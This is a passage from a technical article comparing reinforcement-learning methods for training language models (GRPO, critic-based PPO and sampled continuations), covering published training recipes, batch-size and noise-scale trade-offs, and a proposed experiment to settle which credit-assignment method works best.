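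Such differences also complicate the comparison with ordinary GRPO. On a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, *FlashREINFORCE* averaged 67.1% on three tests and GRPO averaged 60.3% after the same 102,400 responses. But the GRPO run didn't include the other changes to training, so the gap can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

### What large training runs use

Published recipes include both approaches. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on the method of Hou and colleagues, still describes GRPO as widely adopted. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which presents a system for sending updated weights to the processors that generate responses, used GRPO to train software agents with eight responses to each of 64 prompts.

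Z.ai's GLM models are the clearest case of a return to critics. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO for GLM-5.2, with a critic that judges each attempt individually. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and SiliconANGLE report that Z.ai kept single-rollout asynchronous optimization, the critic-based method of Hou and colleagues, for GLM-5.3.

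GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the gains to post-training. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests agents that use a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. This shows that training with a critic can work for a model with about 750 billion parameters, but not that GRPO would have done worse, because both versions used the critic-based method and GLM-5.3 trained on a larger and more varied set of tasks.

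These recipes use fairly small batches. Hou and colleagues used 128 responses per update, and *NeMo-DCR* used 512, as did DeepSeek-R1. Those are the two sizes at which PPO clearly beat GRPO on terminal tasks. Agent training may therefore often use batch sizes at which a critic would help, but a much larger model could have a very different noise scale.

### The missing comparison

None of these comparisons includes fresh continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO and GRPO by running time, but on short solutions and without varying the batch size.

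Continuations leave the alignment in the cosine formula at about 1, as GRPO does, so for this comparison they differ from GRPO only in noise scale and compute. If they multiply the compute per response by $k$, they are worth using only if they reduce the noise scale by more than a factor of $k$. Eight short continuations from a single point 90% of the way through a response roughly double the sampling compute and would have to cut the noise scale by about half. Nine continuations at each of 100 steps generate about 450 times as much text as the response itself, so they would have to cut it several hundredfold. A reduction that large seems unlikely for long reasoning, which makes a few well-chosen restarts more promising to test.

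However, the accuracy of the gradient may not be the only thing that matters. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, sampling eight times as many responses barely improved GRPO, while a restart near the end improved the results. The formula alone can't explain this difference, so the methods need a direct test.

A decisive experiment would train one model on problems that take 10,000 tokens or more and that it solves about half the time. It would compare five ways of assigning credit:

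- GRPO's group average
- a batch average with one response per prompt
- a critic used only as a baseline
- a critic with light bootstrapping
- continuations from one or two points in each response

The researchers would compare the methods at several compute budgets, from small to large. At each budget, every method would get the same number of GPU-hours, including the critic's pretraining and all the continuations. They would tune the batch size, number of updates and learning rate separately for each method, then repeat the best settings with several random seeds. They would also run the comparison on agent tasks to see whether the ranking changes when responses take more compute to generate.

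They should also measure alignment and noise scale during training. This is feasible because Wei and colleagues compressed a language model's gradients enough to compare them when they checked group sizes in mathematics. If the measured cosine alignment predicts which method performs better at each budget, teams could use a short trial to choose a method for a long run. If GRPO catches up once it can make more updates with small batches, much of the critic's apparent advantage came from fixing the number of updates. If the critic keeps its lead at every budget, that would be strong evidence that better credit assignment justifies the compute it requires.
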